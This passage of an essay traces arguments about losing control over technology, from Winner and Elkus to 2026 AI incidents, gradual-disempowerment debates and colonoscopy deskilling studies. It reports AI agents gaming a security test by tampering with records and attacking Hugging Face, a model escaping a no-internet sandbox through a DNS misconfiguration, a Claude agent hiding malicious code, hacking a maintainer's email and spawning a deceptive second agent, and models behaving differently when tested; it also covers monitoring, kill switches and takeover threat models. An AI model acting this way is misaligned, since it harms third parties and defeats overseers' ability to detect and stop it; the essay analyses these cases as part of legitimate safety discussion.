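This is milder than reverse adaptation, at least at first. Someone who saves a letter every two minutes because the program keeps crashing still wants to write the same letter. She has only supplied something the program needs to work, as one would expect from the technological imperative. Her aims would change if she stopped putting tables in her reports because the program garbled them, and later decided that good reports don't have tables.

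### Fighting at machine speed

Elkus's fullest example is the armed forces, which buy information technology to become faster and less centralized. He says they often become more centralized instead, because generals can't resist commanding corporals by video link. Commanders also grow more cautious, since the systems are complicated and fragile. People spend so long learning to operate the equipment that it disrupts their careers.

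The computers then become targets too, because an enemy who breaks into them might switch off the weapons. Even without an attack, operators struggle to keep up with so many machines. As more of the fighting happens at "machine speed", analysts tell their civilian superiors that the only answer is to give machines even more control.

Elkus notices that this looks exactly like the work of Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films that turns on its builders, as though an early version were tricking the armed forces into making it stronger. But "no such proto-Skynet exists", and he thinks Winner would say that none need exist, because people have behaved entirely of their own free will as if something were manipulating them.

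The example is plausible, but Elkus doesn't test it against any particular army or weapon. Some of its steps also point to different conclusions. A general who directs a corporal by video has more control than before, at least over the corporal. And if an enemy's missiles arrive too fast for a person to react, an automatic defense may serve the original purpose of keeping people alive. The armed forces would then be in an ordinary arms race, in which each side automates because the other might. Melman would have asked who sells the equipment and who employs the analysts.

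### How far this is Winner's argument

Elkus gets an important part of Winner right. His remark about free will is very close to Winner's "voluntary determinism", and his point about the missing proto-Skynet conveys the idea that people can lose control without anyone taking it from them.

But Elkus's comparison is on a smaller scale, about one person and one partner. Winner wrote mostly about power grids, railways, aerospace firms and government departments. When he did mention a single person and a device, such as himself and his electric typewriter, he soon moved on to the power company. Elkus's comparison makes dependence vivid, but it hides why dependence can be so hard to escape. A man can end his dependence on Ava by leaving her, but if he sells his car, he still has to travel the twelve miles to his job.

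The comparison also reintroduces a villain, since Ava deceives Smith to get what she wants. People are just as helpless in Forster's story, where the Machine wants nothing. Elkus corrects the comparison when he gets to proto-Skynet, but readers may well remember the abuser better.

Elkus ends by blaming "our own individual and collective weaknesses" for the power that technology has over people. Winner has some sympathy with this view when he writes about sleepwalking, but his account of the technological imperative doesn't depend on people being weak. The family in the distant suburb relies on its car because it needs one, not out of weakness.

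Elkus differs most from Winner in calling the view hopeless and leaving out Winner's remedies. His comparison to an abusive relationship is less hopeless than he makes it sound, because people do leave abusive partners, often after someone outside has helped them see what is happening and offered them somewhere to go. Winner's experiments in unplugging a system would have given people a similar short time outside it.

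### The promised sequel

Elkus seems to have felt that he had gone too far. He writes at the end that "All is not lost for us smelly apes", and promises later posts on why people have more power over their machines than they believe. The nearest thing to a sequel seems to be "Welcoming Our New Robot Overlords", his spring 2021 essay in The New Atlantis, which is not much more cheerful.

Elkus begins by asking what became of the fear of machines taking over the world, which by then seemed to him a joke. A mob had attacked the United States Capitol in January 2021, and people now worried about what others might do online. "The risk comes not from the machines but from ourselves", Elkus writes, in a passage that Mind Matters' *What Your News Feed Will Look Like If Big Tech Runs It* (2021) quotes. People who had once wanted to restrain machines now wanted automated filters to limit what others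 could do online.

Elkus also cites a 1960 essay in which Wiener warned that if people can't interfere with a fast machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really desire. A machine that planned a nuclear war by the rules of a war game might win on points and destroy the country it was defending.

In 2019 Elkus complained that Wiener told the story from the designer's side. In a later essay he complains that Wiener trusted people's real desires too much. If a machine carries out a wish and the result is horrible, the wish itself may have been at fault. Social networks make it harder to tell whether it was, because their users pick up opinions and targets by copying one another, often without knowing who started it. This is closer to reverse adaptation than anything in the earlier essay, since people's aims now change along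 with the system they use.

Elkus ends by asking whether people who have let machines correct their desires will still be able to correct the machines. He also says that the old problem of controlling machines has not gone away just because people have stopped talking about it.

### OpenAI stops its own training

By the summer of 2026, people were again discussing the loss of control over technology. That July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a staff trial of a model trained to work on long tasks. It reported that the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that some of its failures were of kinds the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests and then restored limited use.

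A more serious incident the same month involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer security when the agents cheated to get a good mark. They tampered with records and attacked Hugging Face, as Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) recounts.

This is almost exactly Wiener's problem. The agents had to raise a score, and they did it with a move that the people who wrote the test had not allowed for. A checkers program is safe partly because it can't act beyond the board. A computer that can connect to other computers has no such limit, and its makers can't list every possible move beforehand.

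In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. This kind of training rewards a model for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that if staff could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they were to pause the run immediately.

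The next failure came on September 20, when a research model in training used a mistake in the settings for looking up internet addresses to get limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from IT之家, says OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

The monitoring worked, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically, and no one shut it down by hand for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The August procedure should have settled the matter in about an hour.

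OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes what the company changed. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out so that it can find the gaps. The company explains that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It also built a central switch that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In September, the switch would have saved time only after someone had decided to use it, and the reviewer had difficulty making that decision.

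Elkus was wrong to suggest that this kind of research leads only to increasingly abstract speculation. The behavior he had described in robots that disabled their own sensors appeared in far more capable systems, and engineers had practical work to do about it. But nothing in these incidents resembles his unstoppable monster. People detected the model, understood roughly what it had done and turned it off, though rather late. That is little comfort, since the next model may be better at hiding.

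### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano thinks people may soon be unable to turn such systems off. He helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) quotes him as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and that a president could no more stop them than one person could stop the United States Army.

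His argument starts from the same point as Wiener's. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and as the models improve they find better ways to get the scores. Christiano described a Claude agent to which the UK AI Security Institute had given a difficult task. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and a maintainer of the software stood in its way. The agent tried to hide what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email and set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code.

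Christiano adds that developers can't simply punish the cheating out of a model, because models sometimes learn from the penalties to cheat more cleverly (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). In Gibbs's *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026), he says that models can also notice when someone is testing them and behave differently. Testers now face a modest version of what Elkus treated as a convention of horror stories, in which the creature can see through its human opponents but they can't see into it.

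There are good reasons to doubt the timetable. Infobae repeats several from the news site Gizmodo, which recalled that in September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. Gizmodo also noted that some AI safety organizations raise money and that urgency helps them do so, though it thought it would be cynical to consider only that motive. Christiano says that he has no mathematical model and that any number expresses a subjective opinion. He puts the risk at something like a coin toss if companies build AI as fast as they can, but hopes they will go more slowly and make the risk much lower.

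The numbers deserve less weight than the incidents. Christiano and Wiblin say that the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the course an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over. The Claude agent did treat a person as an obstacle, on a small scale. Neither case involved an ambition to take over, and defeating a government is much harder than deceiving one programmer. Someone may reasonably find the behavior alarming and still think three years is a guess.

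### Do the two problems exclude each other?

Elkus argues that people who worry about superintelligence miss the problem Winner described. Heystee, a scholar at Memorial University in Canada, argues similarly that machines are already out of control in Ellul's sense, and that writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who fear that AI may one day go rogue, have misunderstood the danger. Both arguments can give the impression that one has to choose between worrying about the existing loss of control and worrying about future AI.

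A society could have one problem without the other. It might depend completely on a machine that never disobeyed, or a laboratory might lose control of a model that nobody yet relied on. OpenAI's research model in September was an example of the second, and the company could probably stop its training for 11 days because nobody relied on it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of the competitive disadvantage, but no hospital closed and no bank stopped making payments. The pause tells us little about whether anyone could switch off a faulty model that hospitals and banks were using every hour. The people in charge might be reluctant to do it, as Gavin Newsom was to close the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

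Wiener worried about machines too fast to interrupt. Dependence would make this problem harder to correct, because even a slow machine is hard to interrupt if too many people need it to keep going. Gibbs quotes Christiano's warning that an AI trying to undermine human control could "recruit human allies" and play people with conflicting goals against each other. The easiest allies to recruit might be people whose work would stop if the machine did, and the AI would not have to deceive them.

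Attempts to solve Wiener's problem can also increase dependence. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects people will soon find much of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to check other AI. He also thinks it would be risky to do without these systems while rivals use them, which is the position Elkus's generals were in. Christiano fears a machine takeover, yet he describes much the same process that Elkus offered as the alternative to a takeover.

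OpenAI's leaders now say something similar. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* describes a company blog post from September, which warned that people might lose practical control over AI development as machines did more of the research. InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, have since gone further, arguing that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. If they are right, building a machine that does exactly what people want would solve Wiener's problem without solving Winner's.

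Altman and Brockman propose common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and say that society should decide where to set them. Winner would have liked giving society that decision. But their proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, and it measures progress partly by figures from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't verify.

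## The argument that people could lose control to AI gradually (2019 to 2026)

In *What failure looks like* (2019), seven years before he warned of a takeover, Christiano described a slower way for people to lose control of AI. He writes that catastrophe probably won't take its stereotyped form, in which a malicious machine takes its creators by surprise. In the first half of the essay, people lose control even though the machines only do what people reward them for. The second half is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

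### Getting what people can measure

Christiano starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice can't use trial and error, because the answer depends on what kind of society Bob wants and whether Alice would help create it. Similarly, police can reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any, and investors can get richer on paper without gaining any more control over resources.

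Institutions already favor goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it finds what works by trying an enormous number of possibilities and needs a score to compare them. For example, profit is a rough measure of a company's value to its customers, but a system that searches hard enough for profit will eventually find that manipulating customers and capturing regulators is profitable.

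People would notice some of this and correct the measures. Christiano thinks the corrections would eventually become too complicated for them, so they would also give that job to machines, which would themselves be working towards a score. He doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and intellectuals would argue over whether the AI systems' aims were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that tried to slow down would fall behind.

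Winner's example of school tests shows the same process on a small scale, since teachers came to teach what the tests could measure. But reverse adaptation changes what people want, whereas in Christiano's story many people still want what they wanted before and vaguely sense that something is wrong, while their wishes have less and less effect.

Christiano asserts, but doesn't show, that correcting the measures must become too hard. The school tests give him some support, since the proposed remedy there was another test. But AI might also help with goals that are hard to measure. A system that had read everything Alice ever said in public could be very useful to Bob, if somebody had built it to inform him rather than to win his vote.

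In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano gave three reasons why people could not easily go back after delegating work to AI, which he compared to taking on 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get things done, the system would be strong enough to stop them from going back, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back, if the AI employees count as "people". Winner would have recognized the first reason, but he had nothing like the other two, because his systems could resist people only through those who worked in them.

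### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of how people could lose control to AI gradually. It argues that people could lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will. People keep them doing so partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people to do the work, and a government that ruins its citizens loses its taxpayers and soldiers. They think it is hard to see how much this dependence on people has mattered, because nobody has lived in a society without it.

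AI would remove this protection once it could do the work better and more cheaply. This could happen without anyone intending harm, because a firm that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them with AI. Similar pressures act on ministries, armies and film studios.

In the economy, people would first lose their wages and then their part in business decisions. In culture, AI would produce more and more of the stories, arguments and even companionship that people consume. Until now, ideas that left their followers unable to work or stay alive have tended to die out, and that check would disappear. In politics, a state funded by taxes from AI companies would have little reason to care what its citizens thought, much as some governments with large oil revenues can ignore theirs. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with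 a podcast, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

Kulveit and colleagues think that people's losses of influence in each area would make their losses in the others worse, until they could no longer command resources or influence events, and perhaps could not even keep themselves alive. This would make it harder for people to use their remaining influence in one area to protect themselves in another. Suppose voters want a law that reserves certain jobs for people. The companies that have already replaced their staff with AI will have more money to spend on lobbying and on changing voters' minds. If the law fails, more people lose their wages and the companies grow richer still. Duvenaud expects that many citizens would become something like full-time activists, because they would have to keep persuading the government to pay them their only income.

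*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests taxing the revenue from AI, requiring people to approve important decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. It admits that nobody has a concrete plan that would work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with almost everything in the paper but has little faith in its remedies. He asks what use human approval is if the people giving it don't understand the decision, know that the AI would decide better, and expect to lose their jobs if they slow things down. Winner made the same point about ignorance, except that here specialists would be as ignorant as everyone else.

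### Dependence without being needed

Christiano's essay doesn't mention Winner, and Kulveit and colleagues don't cite him. They cite Christiano and a 2015 article by Allan Dafoe on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. So there is no evidence that Winner influenced these writers, and they seem to have reached a similar conclusion independently of him.

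Kulveit and colleagues start from a different premise than Winner, whose large systems could not work without people. Everyone depended on the power company, but the company also needed engineers to run the generators, households to buy the electricity and officials to approve the lines. Mario Savio's listeners at Berkeley could hope to stop their university because it needed students. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will need AI systems at least as much as they ever needed the power company, but those systems will not need them, so refusing to take part will no longer stop anything.

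This changes the argument from dependence. Winner argues that people lose control because they need the system. In the newer argument, people would need the system anyway, and they lose control because it no longer depends on them. Someone who works on a farm and someone who only eats its food may be equally dependent on it, but only the worker can strike. Winner's remedies also become less effective. A family could still unplug an AI system for a month and learn what it had been doing for them, but doing so would put no pressure on anyone.

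Forster had already imagined this in "The Machine Stops". Kuno tells his mother that people are only the blood corpuscles in the Machine's arteries, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die".

It is less clear how well being needed has protected people in the past. Plantation owners needed their slaves, yet the slaves' lives could be very bad. Rich democracies support many pensioners and severely disabled people whose labor nobody needs. One could reply that these people have relatives and fellow voters who are still needed, and that a society in which nobody is needed would be new. If so, history offers no direct test of the theory.

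### Who would be left in charge?

Many critics accept that most people might lose influence but doubt that everyone would. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), grants that people would no longer earn wages but argues that they would still own the machines. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could make as many copies of a system as they liked, so competition might push its pay down to roughly the cost of running it. Most income would then go to the human owners, and governments could tax the rest.

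Davidson thinks that people with money would also decide what AI-made culture is about, since they would be its customers. He also can't see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power if their AI were aligned, meaning that it reliably did what they wanted. They could ask it whether they were about to lose control, and it would tell them. Only a few dozen people would then have to agree on what to do. He guesses that a world in which AI is aligned and everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

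As in Melman's view of the Pentagon, people here are captives of other people. Davidson readily admits that this is little comfort to anyone who doesn't own part of an AI company.

Kulveit replied online that AI systems in government will serve the institution, not the person at its head. He pointed out that His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects British taxes in the king's name, though the king has very little say in how the money is spent. So someone can keep a title long after losing the power that went with it. But English kings knew they were losing power. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and had him beheaded, and a later king, James II, fled the country. If rulers usually fight that hard to keep power, Davidson is right to expect some resistance from the people at the top.

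The reply about property is stronger. Property rights protect owners only while a state enforces them. Someone who loses their savings today can earn more, but a person who could live only on investments would have no other income if the courts stopped protecting those investments. Owners would therefore depend on the state, which is one of the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to drift away from serving people.

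Davidson also builds the most convincing version of the theory he can, and finds it more persuasive than he expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies competing for customers who like being flattered and don't want to hear about long-term risks. Everyone can still get truthful answers from an AI, but most people stop wanting them, and the companies that sell a more truthful AI keep a small, shrinking share of the market. People hand over more and more decisions because it helps them get ahead of each other, and then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as that an AI's pointless projects are as good a use of resources as any. Winner would have called this reverse adaptation.

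Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might get them more of what they want. This is reasonable, and people already delegate to doctors and pilots without feeling that they have lost control, though a patient can change doctors. Whether people would stay in control after delegating to AI depends largely on whether they could take the decisions back, and Christiano gave reasons to think they couldn't.

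*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models part of this dispute mathematically, as a strong party and a weak one bargaining over what they produce together. The weak party does better than it would on its own if it has some leverage or if the strong party cares about it. In the version the authors compute, the AI's concern for people can be imperfect as long as people's productivity rises as fast as the AI's abilities, which few people expect. The paper also considers the reply that human owners would stay in charge. In that case the owners become the strong party, and everyone else has to hope that the owners care about them. Laws could protect the weak party too, but only if they still bound the strong party after the weak one had lost its leverage. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would.

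### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster while people watch without resisting. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the decline. He calls their account technologically deterministic and cites Winner's 1977 book when he explains the term. The citation is slightly unfair to Winner, who examined technological determinism at length but preferred the word "drift" for his own view.

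Jedlička expects people to organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. He thinks the next protesters may be more effective because many will be skilled professionals. He also imagines an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", people who defend AI's expansion because their jobs and investments depend on it. Winner had seen the same kind of bloc in the cities that built military aircraft.

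He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere, as a "global and permanent" loss of power would require. This is because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party controls companies more tightly.

Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why people would not resist, and Jedlička is right that they say little about it beyond suggesting that automated security forces could hold off a revolt. His examples, however, also fit their theory. The screenwriters won limits on AI because the studios still needed screenwriters, while the Luddites had less to bargain with and lost. If leverage comes from being needed, resistance will work best before AI can do the protesters' jobs, but at that stage it may be hard to persuade people to strike over something that has not happened to them yet.

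### The data center build-out

Building data centers for AI is a present-day example of Winner's technological imperative. AI models need specialized chips, which need memory and a difficult kind of packaging that connects the parts. The chips go into buildings that need cooling equipment, transformers and a grid connection, and the grid then needs more power stations. Companies commit to all this years in advance, as Galbraith would have predicted.

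The largest technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, now together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centers. The industry has borrowed heavily to pay for the data centers and rents many of the buildings on long leases.

Energy forecasters widely expect data centers to use much more electricity by 2030, mainly because of AI. A finished building full of chips is useless until it has power, so a missing grid connection can hold up everything else, as in Winner's chain of reciprocal dependency.

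Engineers can't change how much power a given data center needs, but people can still decide how many data centers to build. A forecast of demand depends on companies and governments keeping to their present plans, and officials can still refuse a building permit or a grid connection. If officials expand the grids mainly because companies have already spent so much, that will be good evidence for Winner's view. If they let projects fail for lack of power, the technological imperative will have proved weaker than it looked.

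The long leases may matter more than the electricity. AI changes month by month, but a company with a long lease on a building has to find a use for it. Collingridge warned against this kind of project. His hedging circle may apply too, if companies build for a generous forecast of demand and then make AI so cheap and hard to avoid that the forecast comes true.

For now, though, interest-group politics explains most of this well. If governments refused permission for any more data centers, investors, builders and chipmakers would lose a lot of money, but nobody would lose electricity. In that respect the build-out resembles the aerospace industry of 1971 more than the power grid. That could change as hospitals, banks and government offices come to rely on the data centers.

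No company can stop the whole race by itself, because if it stopped building, its rivals would carry on and take its customers. The same goes for countries. People in the industry often say this means nobody can stop, but a company can pause its own work, as OpenAI did when it paused training for 11 days in September 2026. A government could also require every company within its borders to slow down together, much as American regulators changed the cars and the fuel at the same time.

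Davidson thinks that wider agreement would not be very hard, since only a few companies and states are in the lead. Mowshowitz thinks it would be extremely hard, and that limiting the use of AI would be even harder than limiting its development, because every business and government office would have a reason to cheat. The Montreal Protocol partly supports both views. It worked partly because CFCs had few producers, as advanced AI does. But DuPont had another product to sell in place of CFCs, and the AI companies have no such substitute. The claim that nobody can stop is therefore roughly true of each chief executive acting alone, but the companies and governments could stop together, though it would be expensive.

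### Talking about AI as if it were the weather

The historian G. Pascal Zachary argues in the Technology and Society article that American leaders of all kinds now speak of AI as an outside force that people must adapt to. His main example is Senator Bernie Sanders's October 2025 video lecture, "AI could wipe out the working class". President Biden called for "safeguards" in his farewell address, and technology executives ask for "guardrails". Zachary points out that a guardrail only keeps a vehicle on the road, and that hardly anyone in these debates asks who should design the engine.

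Zachary is a bit unfair to Sanders, who also blames billionaires, wants to tax them and proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Sanders would be unlikely to propose a shorter week if he thought AI was beyond human control. But Zachary is right that Sanders treats the arrival of the technology as settled and argues only about how to share out the consequences. Winner had objected to the same habit in 1970s technology policy.

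Zachary gives a more worrying example of the effects of believing in inevitability. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American program that built one. Germany never made a sustained effort, and Einstein later regretted signing. So a warning about a dangerous technology can start a race to build it if people conclude that a rival will soon have it anyway. That conclusion was reasonable in 1939, which is partly why such races are hard to avoid.

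Scholars who study technology mostly reject determinism, and Zachary asks why they have had so little effect on how everyone else talks. He returns to "Where Technological Determinism Went", an essay published about 25 years ago, in which Winner wrote that most people outside the universities believe they "must scramble to catch up" with developments that nobody can deliberate about. Winner thought the constructivists' methods were useful for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" for dealing with present ones. Zachary wants scholars to return to Winner and take the constraints that technology imposes more seriously.

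Jedlička and Zachary could both be right, although their advice seems opposite, because they are addressing different people. Jedlička thinks that AI forecasters pay too little attention to politics, while Zachary thinks his academic colleagues pay too little attention to constraints.

### Did people ever have control?

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a more basic objection to gradual disempowerment in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), asking, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" He points out that a single person has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, and would be helpless if everyone else joined forces to exploit them. This hardly ever happens, because people don't collude that well. He expects AI systems to have many owners and to collude no better, so that checks and balances will continue to protect people.

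Mowshowitz answers that the theory requires only that people fail to cooperate with one another, and that many owners let their AI systems run without supervision because supervised ones lose money. The AI systems don't have to collude. Cowen doesn't mention that his lone individual is also safe because other people usually gain more by trading with someone who can work than by robbing them. If that person had nothing to offer, checks and balances among the powerful might not protect them much.

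In his essay *Are We Losing Control?*, Edward Lee, an engineer who wrote software for 40 years, agrees with Cowen that people are not losing control. His reason is that "we can't lose what we don't have". For most of his career he believed that his programs were purely the result of his own decisions, a belief he now calls "digital creationism". He now thinks the programming languages, libraries and other tools he used shaped his programs more than he did, and that users then decided which programs survived. Facebook, for example, changes its users, who then change Facebook. In his view, people and technology evolve together, and software engineers are merely a source of mutations.

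Lee concludes that lawmakers should stop expecting to control technology by regulating the companies that make it. He complains that privacy laws have mostly produced annoying pop-ups. He thinks outlawing particular technologies won't work, and would rather educate users and gently nudge the whole process with incentives and penalties.

The last claim is too strong, since governments did outlaw leaded petrol and CFCs, and the bans worked. People can also have some control over a technology without having a designer's complete control. To assume otherwise is to accept the all-or-nothing idea of mastery that Winner had criticized. Somebody also still has to decide which way Lee's nudges should push.

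His picture of evolution is more useful, and it bears on gradual disempowerment in a way he doesn't discuss. He quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copy boats that come back, and a bad boat sinks before anyone can copy it, so one could say that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". The good boats suited the fishermen very well, though nobody designed them from scratch, because a boat that drowned its crew did not return. If the boats could fish without a crew, builders would still copy the ones that came back, but a boat would no longer have to keep people alive to be copied.

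## Evidence on whether people become dependent on AI (2025 to 2026)

Gradual disempowerment is an argument about the future, but researchers can already test whether people are becoming dependent on AI. Twenty years ago experts could only guess, and Pew Research Center's *Scenario Three* (2006) records their reactions to a prediction about 2020. In that prediction, automated systems would have taken over activities such as surveillance and security so completely that "technology beyond our control" would create dangers and dependencies that nobody would recognize until they were impossible to reverse.

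Many of the engineers disagreed. Fred Baker, who chaired the board of the Internet Society, wrote that no computer would be completely out of control until it could stop people from unplugging it. The programmer Seth Finkelstein called the prediction "the AI bogeyman", which is always about 20 years away. Many sociologists and government officials took it more seriously. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, thought that people always have control but often choose to give it up, as when an airline agent says that "the computer won't allow it". Her view is closer to Winner's argument than Baker's is, because airline staff could unplug the computer, but the airline couldn't sell tickets without it.

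It is hard to say whether the prediction came true. If someone saw no irreversible dependence in 2020, a believer could reply that people had not recognized it yet. The word "dependencies" also covers several different things. For example, a courier may use a navigation app on every trip, forget how to find her way without it, or follow it down a road that a sign says is closed. She may also be unable to give it up, because her employer schedules more deliveries than anyone could make with a paper map.

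Frequent use, loss of skill, deference in judgment and inability to leave often go together, but each can occur without the others. A courier who knows the city may still be unable to stop using a navigation app, while a tourist who needs it to get around can stop when the holiday ends. Winner's argument is mainly about inability to leave, and the other kinds of dependence matter to it because they can make leaving harder.

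### Having a tool and using it

Frequent use is the easiest kind of dependence to measure, but the least informative about control. Access to AI does not guarantee use. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in mathematics practiced on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, during a compulsory daily session. They could click once to open Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gave hints but not answers.

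In the second year, 96 percent of the students tried the tutor at least once. But a typical student wrote to it on only about one practice day in three, and in 17 percent of the sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers to the tutor's questions, or clicks on suggested prompts. Khan Academy's leaders admitted that the tutor had been "a non-event" for most students, and in January 2026 the organization set it to open by default.

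Programmers have been much keener on AI that does the work for them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found that students preferred an AI agent that wrote their code because it was quick and easy, even though they said they understood the result less well. The comparison is loose, because these were different people doing different tasks, but it suggests that people readily take up AI that saves them effort and often ignore AI that requires it. That would give companies a commercial reason to build the first kind.

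Many experts expect the same. Pew Research Center's *Themes from those who expect tech will not be designed* (2023) collects the views of people who doubted that users would have much control over AI-assisted decisions by 2035. Many of them thought that people value convenience and will keep letting systems they can't inspect decide for them. Others blamed the owners, including Peter Lunenfeld, a professor at UCLA, who thought AI was less likely to take control by itself than to be "taken control of from the start" by those who already have power, which is also Melman's view. The experiments are a better guide than these opinions.

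### Doctors who worked without the software again

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A main purpose is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks.

Four Polish clinics introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how often the same 19 doctors found adenomas without the software before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

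The researchers did not assign the doctors to work with or without AI for the whole period, and other things changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists instead. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every possible difference between the two groups.

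One of the study's figures doesn't fit well with the theory that the doctors had lost skill. In the months after the software arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before it arrived. If the patients were similar and the software helps, the rate should have risen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit because the unaided doctors in those trials had already become worse. That is possible, and the drop could be chance, but a change in the patients or the workload would explain both this decline and the one in unaided detection.

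In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp at least five millimeters wide in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the software, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 39.5 and then to 36.3 percent, but the gap between the first and last stages almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. So neither group lost skill, and the less experienced doctors gained no lasting skill from the software.

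Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival groups. The Polish doctors worked without the software on one day and with it on another, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary. If so, the doctors still knew how to recognize an adenoma but may have been looking less carefully because they were used to the software's help. An experiment by Troya and colleagues, which both studies cite, found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on.

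The Norwegian trial has its own weaknesses. The doctors judged the size of polyps by eye, and two of the beginners did fewer than 20 examinations in the last stage. The beginners also took part for so long that they would probably have improved anyway. But the trial's design is close to Winner's proposal to disconnect a system and see what happens. The clinics managed well without the software, so they were free to stop using it.

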